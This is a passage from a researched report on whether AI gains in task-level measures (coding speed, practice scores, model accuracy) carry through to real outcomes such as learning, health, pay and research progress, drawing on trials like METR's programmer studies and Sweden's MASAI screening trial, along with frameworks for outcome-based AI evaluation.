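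The index's measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call *autoflation*, omits failed attempts. For each project, it takes the lower of the freelancer's price and the price of a successful AI attempt. When the AI fails, the project counts at the freelancer's price, with nothing added for the money spent on the AI or the time it took to discover the failure. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have.

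The projects also came with complete briefs from freelancers who had already finished the work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. One project they kept was an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An evaluator can decide in a few minutes whether the company would accept the advertisement, but learning whether it brought in any customers would take months.

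## Studies that measured both the task and the outcome

Some researchers have measured both how an AI system affected a task and the outcome that followed. Most used random assignment, as the welfare evaluators did. Several tested models that were one to three years old by late 2026, and newer models might do better on either measure.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI saves programmers time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks,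 whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

The result was the percentage change in the time a task took:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The time included any changes the programmer made after a colleague had reviewed the work.

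| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers took longer with AI but still believed it had saved them time. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, but misjudged how AI affected those times.

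Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the lottery because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier studies in real workplaces had counted lines of code or finished changes and found gains of 14 to 51 per cent. But an AI may write more lines to do the same job, and a programmer can split one change into several. In METR's trial, people with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a count of lines would have shown a large gain even though the tools slowed the work down.

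Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The net-time formula subtracts the time spent on instructions, waiting and checking, which here exceeded the time saved.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent slower. The setting was also unusual. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and much of what a newcomer would need to know was not written down. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

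### Why the second trial was harder to run

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task unattended. METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds savings of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context, which may help explain why METR's overall estimate was only about 6 per cent.

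METR considers its own figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

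A trial can miss a large saving if programmers leave out the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 per cent. If she enters only the first eight tasks in the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing, so the real bias was probably much smaller.

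Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not easily say how long either had taken. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others told METR that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, so the time saved on a given task might not match the value they gained. METR (2026) therefore surveyed people in May 2026, asking separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. It calls such surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities, as the first trial had shown.

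The two trials together suggest that the slowdown of early 2025 had disappeared by the end of that year for at least some programmers. They do not show how large the later saving was.

### What people did with a chatbot's medical advice

In software, the person who instructs the AI usually also judges its work. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a headache may not be able to do either well.

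Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any other source and mostly chose a search engine.

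Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition 34 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 44 per cent of the time. They did no better than the control group on either question.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the trial's data to find out where the correct conditions were lost.

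| Who described the problem, and who answered | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Doctors described it in one message, model answered | 95% |
| Ordinary users described it in one message, model answered | 83% |
| Ordinary users described it over a conversation, model answered | 64% |
| Ordinary users talked to the model, then answered themselves | 34% |

About half of the loss came before the model gave its answer. People left out symptoms that a doctor would have mentioned, and the models did worse over a conversation than with a single message. Researchers could detect this half by testing models on what patients really write. The other half came between the model's answer and the person's decision, so no test of the model alone can detect it. A person might see the right condition in a list of possibilities and pick another. Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each step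 depends on the order in which the steps are taken, and that the split may differ in other settings.

Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers. But a higher score on the doctors' descriptions would be poor evidence of this, because the 2024 models already scored 95 per cent and had almost no room to improve. The trial's final measure is also not a direct measure of health, since the participants were acting out a case. Someone with real chest pain might read the answer more carefully.

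Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which an AI assisted health workers. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and they preferred the notes they wrote with the AI's help. But they were no better at directing tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them. The workers' opinion of the notes was easy to collect, but it would have been a misleading measure of whether the right patients were tested.

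### More cancers found, and then fewer missed

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden had a better outcome. Its AI was a specialised program called Transpara, which looks for signs of cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the program first gave every mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The program also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022.

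The early measure was the number of cancers found at screening. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more, with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. This was encouraging, but it didn't show whether the women were better off, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those would lead only to unnecessary treatment.

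A more informative measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled screening. They include tumours that radiologists missed and others that grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. If AI had found only harmless extra cancers, the number of interval cancers would not have changed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the two-year results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

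| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded. AI also saved nearly half the readings, so even an unchanged rate would have been a good result for hospitals short of radiologists.

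Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. The other 65 might have been found at the next screening or some years later, or might never have caused harm, and chance could explain part of the gap. The number of extra detections therefore overstates how many women avoided a late diagnosis within two years. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening has a similar weakness, because every harmless cancer that AI helps to find adds to it.

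Even interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent. Measuring an effect on deaths would take many more years and probably many more women.

### Practice scores and the exam

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the example of the pupil who does her algebra homework with a chatbot. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam on the same material without help. A lottery decided which classes could use AI during practice, and which kind.

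Both chatbots used GPT-4, then the leading model. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, called GPT Tutor, was told to give hints instead of the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
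| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. This raised their practice scores, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but they skipped the work that would have taught them the method. Pupils with the tutor had to do more of the work themselves. Their practice scores were more than twice as high as those of pupils without AI, but their exam results were about the same.

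Practice scores fail Prentice's test here. Among pupils who practised with only their books and notes, solving more problems was a sign of knowing more maths, but a pupil with a chatbot could get the same practice score and know less. The AI changed how practice scores related to exam scores, much as Minnesota's new benefit rules changed how earnings related to income. A school that used past records to predict exam results from practice scores would have forecast large gains for both groups with AI.

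The practice scores ranked the two AI systems correctly, since the tutor's pupils did better than the chatbot's on both measures. But the scores were misleading about whether either system was better than no AI. A test that compares only AI systems with one another would not show this.

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. METR's programmers also overestimated how much AI had helped them.

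Because the tutor differed from the ordinary chatbot in two ways, the experiment cannot show whether the hints or the teachers' solutions prevented the harm. The exam also came straight after the practice, so the experiment did not measure whether pupils who had relied on the chatbot would later catch up through ordinary study, or fall further behind if they kept using it.

### Time saved at work, and pay

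In an office, finishing the task may be all that matters, and nobody needs to learn from it. Saving time then benefits someone, though not necessarily the worker.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and again in 2024. Their data cover 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots looked especially useful, such as accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. Workers were not randomly assigned to use chatbots, so they compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared for workers who took up chatbots and workers who did not. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not.

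Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed detectably in any of the occupations. The overall estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent, so they would have detected the change if the whole saving had gone into pay. Most workers said they had spent the time on other tasks, and some had new work because of AI, such as teachers who now checked homework for signs of chatbot use.

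Earnings may have stayed flat because employers or customers received most of the benefit of the time saved. Or workers may have saved less time than they thought. The figure for time saved comes from their own estimates, and METR's programmers had estimated a 20 per cent saving when they were losing time. Official pay records cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not measure how much anyone produced.

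*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, uses survey answers from almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had affected neither their productivity nor their employment in the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. The answers are impressions, and executives may not notice a change of 1 per cent.

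Automatic records from software teams avoid that problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data the company Faros AI had collected by May 2026 on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual programmers were still getting more done with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

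These growth rates show that a firm could count its programmers' output accurately and still miss the extra work for the people who reviewed the code or repaired it later. They do not show that the teams lost on balance. If failures were rare to begin with, they could multiply and still do less damage than the extra output was worth. The records also have no control group, and code could have become buggier for other reasons, such as a push to release products sooner.

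### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies have an unusual interest in this question. If AI speeds up their research, that research will produce better AI, which could speed up the research again. How much of the code AI writes is easiest to count, but the companies care more about how quickly their models improve.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that the company's AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

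AI can take over a large part of the work and still leave the whole project only a little faster. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the time a research project needs, and AI makes the coding *k* times faster. If nothing else changes, then:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c/k)

If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times faster, because the rest of the time is spent choosing what to try, waiting for models to train and working out what the results mean. This calculation underestimates the speedup if faster coding lets researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and overestimates it if they then have to wait for computers to run them on.

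Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant help that had not yet made the research as a whole much faster. He was giving a judgement rather than a measurement, and the programmers' trial is a reason for caution about such judgements from people who use AI every day.

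Anthropic let METR, an outside group, spend 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026 looking for the same effect. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

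The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the most recent unreleased models.

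The later rate could also have looked fast because the starting period was unusually slow. That seems unlikely for the industry as a whole, because Epoch AI had already found that progress on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. But Anthropic's own early rate could still have been low.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI's help would then have made progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). By the formula above, faster coding alone could do that only if coding had taken at least 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, AI must also have helped in other ways. But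 METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public figures suggest. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

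Google and METR could both be right, since they examined different companies, but METR's estimate relies on an index of task scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to more complicated work. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its own finding of faster progress may not hold where correct work is hard to verify. Model progress is a final outcome for a research laboratory, but it is still an early measure for anyone who wants to use the models.

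### Where the gains went

The table sorts the cases by how much of the early gain remained.

| Case | Early measure | Later measure | What became of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at Anthropic, 2026 | AI's help with research | Rate of progress on benchmarks | Carried through, by METR's estimate |
| Swedish breast screening | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Probably carried through in part |
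| Danish workplaces | Time that users said they saved | Earnings and hours | Shrank to nothing detectable |
| Research at Google, October 2026 | Parts of the research that AI automated | Speed of the research as a whole | No significant gain |
| Pupils with GPT Tutor | Practice scores | Exam scores | Shrank to nothing detectable |
| Public with medical chatbots | Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy of people using it | Disappeared |
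| Pupils with an ordinary chatbot | Practice scores | Exam scores | Reversed |
| Programmers, early 2025 | Lines of code, expected time saved | Measured time | Reversed |

(METR's second trial of programmers is missing because its estimates are too uncertain to place.)

Part of the difference is whether the early measure included the people who would use the AI. In Sweden, researchers counted the cancers that radiologists found with the program's help, so the count already reflected any confusion or distrust among the radiologists. The medical chatbots' 95 per cent accuracy came from tests without patients, and most of it disappeared when ordinary people had to describe the problem and act on the reply.

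In the Turkish school, the practice scores came from pupils using the chatbot, but even those scores did not predict how they would do on the exam. Pupils took the exam alone, and the ordinary chatbot had replaced the effort that would have taught them. A radiologist can keep relying on her program as long as she has it. If she lost it, her own skill would matter as the pupils' did, and the Swedish results do not show how well she would do without it.

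In other cases the gain was real, or at least plausible, but it affected only a small part of what determined the outcome. Saving an hour a week is too little to change most people's pay, even if the employer wants to share the gain, and faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a research project. Such gains could affect outcomes later, as AI takes on more of the work. Google and Anthropic may appear to differ partly because AI was doing more of the work at one than at the other.

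Unlike the loss of welfare benefits, these losses followed no published schedule. They depended on how people used the AI and how its makers had set it up. In Turkey, a few lines of instruction and some teachers' notes were enough to remove the harm. An estimate of how much of a task gain carries through to the outcome is therefore likely to go out of date faster than a benefit reduction rate.

The table also can't show how often task gains fail to improve final outcomes. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) gathered 28 cases from education, medicine, law and software in which AI did well on a benchmark but disappointed in use. They call one common pattern *temporal collapse*, in which evaluators mistake what people can do with AI today for a lasting ability, and the Turkish pupils fit this pattern well. But because they set out to collect failures, their cases can't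 show how common failure is. Researchers are also more likely to publish, and readers to remember, a trial in which the task score and the final outcome disagree than one in which AI improved both.

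## Ways to build outcomes into AI evaluation

Because the welfare evaluators had planned from the start to measure income, they discovered that it had stayed flat. Researchers have proposed several ways to plan AI evaluations like this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an organisation changes its policy when it adopts a predictive system, such as one that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, so evaluators should measure what the system does to decisions and to people's lives, as they would for any other change of policy.

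In a large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested the best job programme for each jobseeker. They largely ignored it, so the suggestions could not have helped many people, however good they were. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising system based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

### One farming tool at four levels

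*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) describes four levels of testing for AI products meant to reduce poverty or improve health and education. The framework comes from The Agency Fund, which supports such products; the Center for Global Development, a think tank; and J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials.

1. Model: does the AI give good answers?
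2. Product: do people use it and come back?
3. User: do they think, feel or act differently?
4. Impact: are they healthier, richer or better educated than they would have been without it?

San Diego's SWIM reached the third level, since more mothers found work, and fell short at the fourth.

Digital Green's FarmerChat app advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries on crops, livestock and pests. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, follows the app through the levels of evaluation. On one set of crop questions, extra training raised the model's average recall, the share of correct responses it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. This large improvement doesn't show whether farmers will use the app.

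At the second level, the share of people who completed sign-up rose by 21 per cent after Digital Green removed a long registration form. Queries rose by 31 per cent when a phone company stopped charging for the data the app used. Farmers who opened illustrated stories had longer sessions, though they may have stayed because they were confused. None of these results show whether farmers followed the advice.

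In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had done something on their farm because of FarmerChat. This is third-level evidence, but it measures an outcome and not the app's impact on it, because some of those farmers might have done the same after talking to a neighbour. A farmer who sprays her maize on the app's advice gains only if the extra harvest is worth more than the pesticide cost. Digital Green is now running randomised trials with two research institutions to find out whether the advice helps, but has not yet reported results.

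Letrus, a Brazilian system that gives pupils feedback on their essays, has passed the fourth level. In a randomised trial in the state of Espírito Santo, pupils who used it scored higher on national writing tests, and the state then extended the system to all its schools.

Abrol and colleagues advise funders to wait until a product works and people use it before demanding an impact trial. This saves money, since a chatbot is unlikely to raise incomes if people don't use it. But a useful product can fail the early levels. A farmer who gets a clear answer about when to plant may have no reason to return until next season, so the app would score badly on retention. A team that needs high retention to win its next grant also has a reason to make the app more absorbing, whether or not that helps farmers.

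The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends tracking at least one early warning sign of harm and checking, outside the app, that the app's measures are linked to real outcomes. It also warns that no single early measure can reliably predict long-term outcomes.

### When the user is not the person who should benefit

The four levels follow the person who uses the AI, but IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* points out that this person is often not the one the product is meant to help. IDinsight, which evaluates social programmes, gives the example of a tool that helps rural midwives spot high-risk pregnancies. Suppose midwives use it perfectly and refer 100 more women to hospital. If only 60 can find transport and the hospital has beds for 30 of them, most of the benefit is lost after the referral.

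An AI tool can also change the behaviour of people who never use it. A teacher might prepare less for topics that she thinks the AI tutor has taken over. IDinsight therefore wants a *process evaluation* before any impact trial. Researchers write down what each person and office must do for the tool to work, then use interviews, observation and records to check whether that happens. The Center for Global Development's playbook now includes them too.

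A process evaluation could have found the missing hospital beds without the cost of a trial. But it cannot show that the women are better off, because the treatment may not help even if everyone does as planned. IDinsight would also wait for good delivery before starting the trial. If researchers first arrange transport and hospital beds, though, the result applies to clinics with that support. A health ministry that plans to hand out the tool without that support needs a trial in ordinary clinics, even if the result is disappointing.

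### Rules for a trial of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments in which a lottery decides who gets access to an AI system. Several concern people who ignore the lottery's result. Suppose researchers offer a farming chatbot to 1,000 randomly chosen farmers, 400 of whom use it, and make no offer to another 1,000. A year later, average income is $20 higher in the group that received the offer, counting users and non-users alike. This $20 is the *intention-to-treat* effect, the effect of making the offer. The effect on those who used the chatbot because of the offer is:

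effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ (share using it in the programme group − share using it in the control group)

If nobody in the control group used the chatbot, the effect of using it is $20 ÷ 0.4 = $50. If 15 per cent of the control group used it anyway, the effect is $20 ÷ 0.25 = $80. Both figures assume that the offer changes income only by getting people to use the chatbot. Comparing the 400 users with the other farmers would lose the benefit of the lottery, because keen farmers may be more likely to use a chatbot and to earn more even without it.

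Under the guidelines, the main result is the effect of offering people the chatbot, and the effect on those who use it serves as a check. A government deciding whether to distribute the chatbot needs to know the effect of the offer, though the chatbot's designers may learn more from the effect on users. The welfare experiments similarly reported the effect of being assigned to a program, so San Diego's earnings gain averages in people who never took part.

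Researchers should also keep the same version of the model throughout the trial, since a supplier's update could change the treatment partway through. They should choose in advance one main outcome that measures what they care about, because AI can easily raise proxies such as speed or answer length. They should also look for harms, including loss of skill.

For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines replace the usual 5 per cent significance threshold with one of 0.5 per cent. This makes false alarms rarer but requires larger trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 175 people per group under the usual threshold and about 296 under the stricter one. A team that could recruit only 175 per group would miss a real effect of that size, even a harmful one, half the time under the stricter threshold.

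The guidelines have other drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable, and small teams may struggle to meet them. Keeping the model version fixed also makes the treatment less realistic, since most people's software changes while they use it.

### Scoring what people can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to score changes in people's abilities instead of the quality of an AI's output. They define an AI system's *utility* for a particular person, goal and setting as:

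utility = capability after using the AI − capability before

"Before" can mean what the person could do before she ever used the AI, or what she can do without it on the same day. Suppose a pupil solves 10 of 20 problems in September, before she has used the AI. In December she solves 12 alone and 17 with the AI. The AI helps her solve 5 more problems that day, and she solves 2 more on her own than she did in September.

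Neither figure measures the AI's effect on her learning. If similar pupils without AI improved from 10 to 14 over the same months, she probably solved 2 fewer problems than she would have without it. A change since September is therefore an outcome level, not an impact. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend comparing people with and without AI, but their formula could be filled in without that comparison.

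*Jobs Without Income* also favors publishing separate results for each kind of person affected over a single overall score. In an invented example, a company considers giving a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security reviewers. Any overall score depends on how much weight the company gives each group.

Following all these people for months is expensive. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest reducing the cost by simulating users with AI models, but they acknowledge that a simulated junior engineer may share the blind spots of the system under test. They would therefore check simulations against data from real users first and would not justify a release with simulations alone.

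In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations between ten AI models and simulated teenagers and adults, and had an AI judge score the replies. The models showed the desired behaviour, such as helping a pupil to reason for herself, in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Despite the benchmark's name, these are first-level results about the models, because the study did not measure any real person's learning or health. The scores could become a useful surrogate if later trials found that people do better with higher-scoring models.

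Unaided ability is not always the right outcome to measure. A farmer who always has her phone may not need to remember the planting advice.

### When an offline score can replace a live test

Companies with many users often run *A/B tests*, live experiments that randomly give some users a new version of a product and the rest the old one. They also run cheaper offline tests, in which an AI judge may grade sample outputs. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, works out when a good offline result is enough to release a change without an A/B test. In the paper's invented example, an AI answers customers' complaints. The offline score is the share of sample replies that are correct, and the live outcome is the share of complaints that the AI resolves without human help and without the customer returning within seven days.

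To test whether an offline score predicts a live outcome, a company needs to know how each past change to its product affected both. If changes that raised the score more also tended to raise the outcome more, the score can help predict how the next change will affect the outcome. Statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*. The regression of income gains on earnings gains across 20 welfare programmes was the same kind of test.

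Prentice's test, by contrast, concerns people within a single experiment, and Schultzberg proves that a measure can pass either test and fail the other. In one constructed example, the whole effect passes through the surrogate within every experiment, but a higher surrogate means a better outcome in some experiments and a worse one in others. A gain in the surrogate therefore can't be used to predict whether the next change will help.

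Sampling error makes the link between the two effects look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the offline effects × reliability of the live effects

Reliability here is the share of measured variation between changes that is real. With a true R² of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the company would observe an R² of only 0.24. To correct this, Schultzberg subtracts the known sampling variance from each measured variance and recalculates R².

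Even the corrected R² does not decide whether to release a particular change. The deciding figure is the probability that the live effect is zero or negative, given the offline gain *x*:

P(live effect ≤ 0 | offline gain = x)

The company chooses the risk it will accept, say 10 per cent, and releases the change if this probability is no higher. It drops the change if the probability of a positive live effect is 10 per cent or less, and runs an A/B test in all other cases. To calculate the probability, Schultzberg assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. In the customer-service example, with all figures in percentage points, this gives:

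predicted live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true live gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. The table applies the formula to three offline gains.

| Offline gain | Predicted live gain | Probability of no gain or a loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% | Release (the threshold) |
| 4.00 | 0.38 | 4% | Release |

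Under this rule the company would skip the A/B test for about 20 per cent of changes, releasing 14 per cent and dropping 6 per cent, and would test the other 80 per cent. That is a modest reduction in testing, even though the R² of 0.6 is higher than the 0.44 in the welfare regression.

### What the past experiments show

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 comparisons remained. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

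The measurements were reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points, and the largest possible gain was 100, so it sent every headline to an A/B test.

This shows that the rule can detect a useless score, but it is weak evidence about offline tests of AI. No AI product was tested, and clarity is an odd predictor of clicks, since a headline that hides the point may attract more of them. Clicks are also only a second-level measure, so a score that predicted them perfectly could still be a poor guide to whether readers learned anything.

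Evidence from AI products is mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with A/B test results for 20 versions of a coding assistant. Some scores correlated with particular outcomes. For example, one benchmark's measure of unwanted suggestions correlated with how often programmers dismissed suggestions. But the paper does not present any benchmark as proven to predict how versions will rank in live use.

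*A/B Agent* (2026) is more encouraging. An AI judge's overall scores for product strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with live results (R² of about 0.45). Given one helpful and one harmful strategy, the judge would score the helpful one higher about 87 per cent of the time.

That last figure is more informative than a count of correct predictions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns that published collections of A/B tests consist mostly of successes. A judge that always picks the new web page over the old one would be right 75 to 85 per cent of the time but would not help anyone decide which pages to release.

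AI judges can also be biased towards one version. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a change raises the share of correct replies by 2 percentage points. If the judge fails to recognise an extra 3 percentage points of correct replies because of the new version's style, the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias, so people have to check samples from both versions.

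### If the model is replaced before the trial ends

The main objection to all these trials is that they are too slow. By the end of a growing season or school year, the developer may have replaced the model. IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact* reports a related complaint from Temina Madon, a co-founder of The Agency Fund, that many organisations turn to randomised trials before they understand how people experience their product.

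Newer models won't necessarily produce better outcomes than older ones, so an old result can't safely be treated as a minimum. A more accurate version of the Turkish school's ordinary chatbot, for example, would give pupils more correct answers to copy, which could raise their practice scores without teaching them any more.

Some trials can be short. The Turkish experiment needed only four sessions because the exam followed each practice. But a short trial needs as many people as a long one to detect the same effect, and it misses whatever happens later. In Connecticut, a trial that ended before the 21-month time limit would have shown a large income gain but not its later collapse.

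IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends alternating full trials with A/B tests. Once the product's design has settled, a full trial compares people who have the product with people who do not. A/B tests then compare each new version with the last. They are quicker and cheaper than a full trial because everyone in them already uses the product. When the product, its users or the alternatives have changed enough, the team runs another full trial.

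A/B tests between versions of a product don't measure whether it still beats having no product. Suppose a tutor raises test scores by 5 points in its first trial, and three later versions each add 1 point. The total gain is 8 points only if the original 5 have lasted. If pupils have lost interest in the tutor, or schools without it have improved, the true gain could be much lower. A team that keeps every winning version will also count some lucky results as progress.

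The Center for Global Development's playbook recommends keeping a *hold-out group* that continues without the product, which would reveal such a decline. But people in that group miss any benefit for longer, and they may start using a free chatbot. The trial would then compare the tutor with the chatbot instead of with ordinary teaching.

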